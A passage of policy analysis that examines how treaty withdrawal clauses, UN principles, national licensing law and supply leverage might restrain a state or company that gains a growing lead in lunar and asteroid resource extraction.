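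The withdrawal clause would also restrain a leading state fairly well, because a state that gave notice when its lead began would remain bound until the lead was over. It could give notice earlier, but that would warn everyone of its plans. It could also break the treaty openly, but its rivals would later catch up and would no longer trust it. The non-binding principles impose no such delay, so a government that wanted to use them to restrain its companies would need to write them into law beforehand.

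The main danger is that the leading state or company might not need to break any rules. In one year it could occupy the best sunlit ground and start work in the richest craters, while sharing information and avoiding its neighbours' equipment. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the July 2025 draft limits its share. It might then strongly support rules on safety zones and non-interference, because they would protect the sites it already had.

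Even if the UN principles included a limit, a state with a one-year lead might ignore it. The ground would be most valuable during that year, and the state's rivals might later accept the result to avoid a dispute. A limit in the leading state's own licensing law would be more likely to be obeyed, especially if the legislature passed it before anyone knew which company would benefit from breaking it.

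### A lead that keeps growing

If the lead kept growing, most of these reasons to comply would weaken. Having to wait a year to leave the Outer Space Treaty would do the leader little harm, because it would be even further ahead when the year was up. Rivals could threaten to retaliate, but each year they would have less that the leader wanted. They might see a breach clearly but have no way to reverse it.

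It would then matter a great deal whether the leader was a company or a state. A government could still control a company that depended on it for launch permits, electricity and computing centres. It would need to act while the company still depended on it, because it would remain responsible under the treaty even if it lost practical control. The treaty's drafters assumed that governments could supervise private operators, but this might no longer be true if one company's industry grew much faster than the rest of the country's economy.

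A leading state would have no government above it to enforce the rules. Its legislature or courts might insist that it keep its promises, and its leaders might want a reputation for doing so. These restraints are real but depend on that country's politics, so they cannot reassure anyone else for long.

Some rules might survive because the leader gives up so little by following them. A state with factories across many asteroids could leave part of a lunar ridge to other countries with little loss. The debris figures suggest that operators often follow rules that require almost nothing of them, even without enforcement. A duty to share a fixed percentage of all output would be much harder to sustain, because the amount owed would grow with the industry.

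Other countries could improve their chances by seeking commitments while the leader still depended on their supplies. For example, they could sell it chips only if it accepted a binding limit at the lunar poles and regular inspections. They would lose this leverage if the leader became self-sufficient, but by then they might already have equipment on the protected ground. To take the site, the leader would have to remove or obstruct that equipment, which would be a much more visible breach than occupying empty ground.
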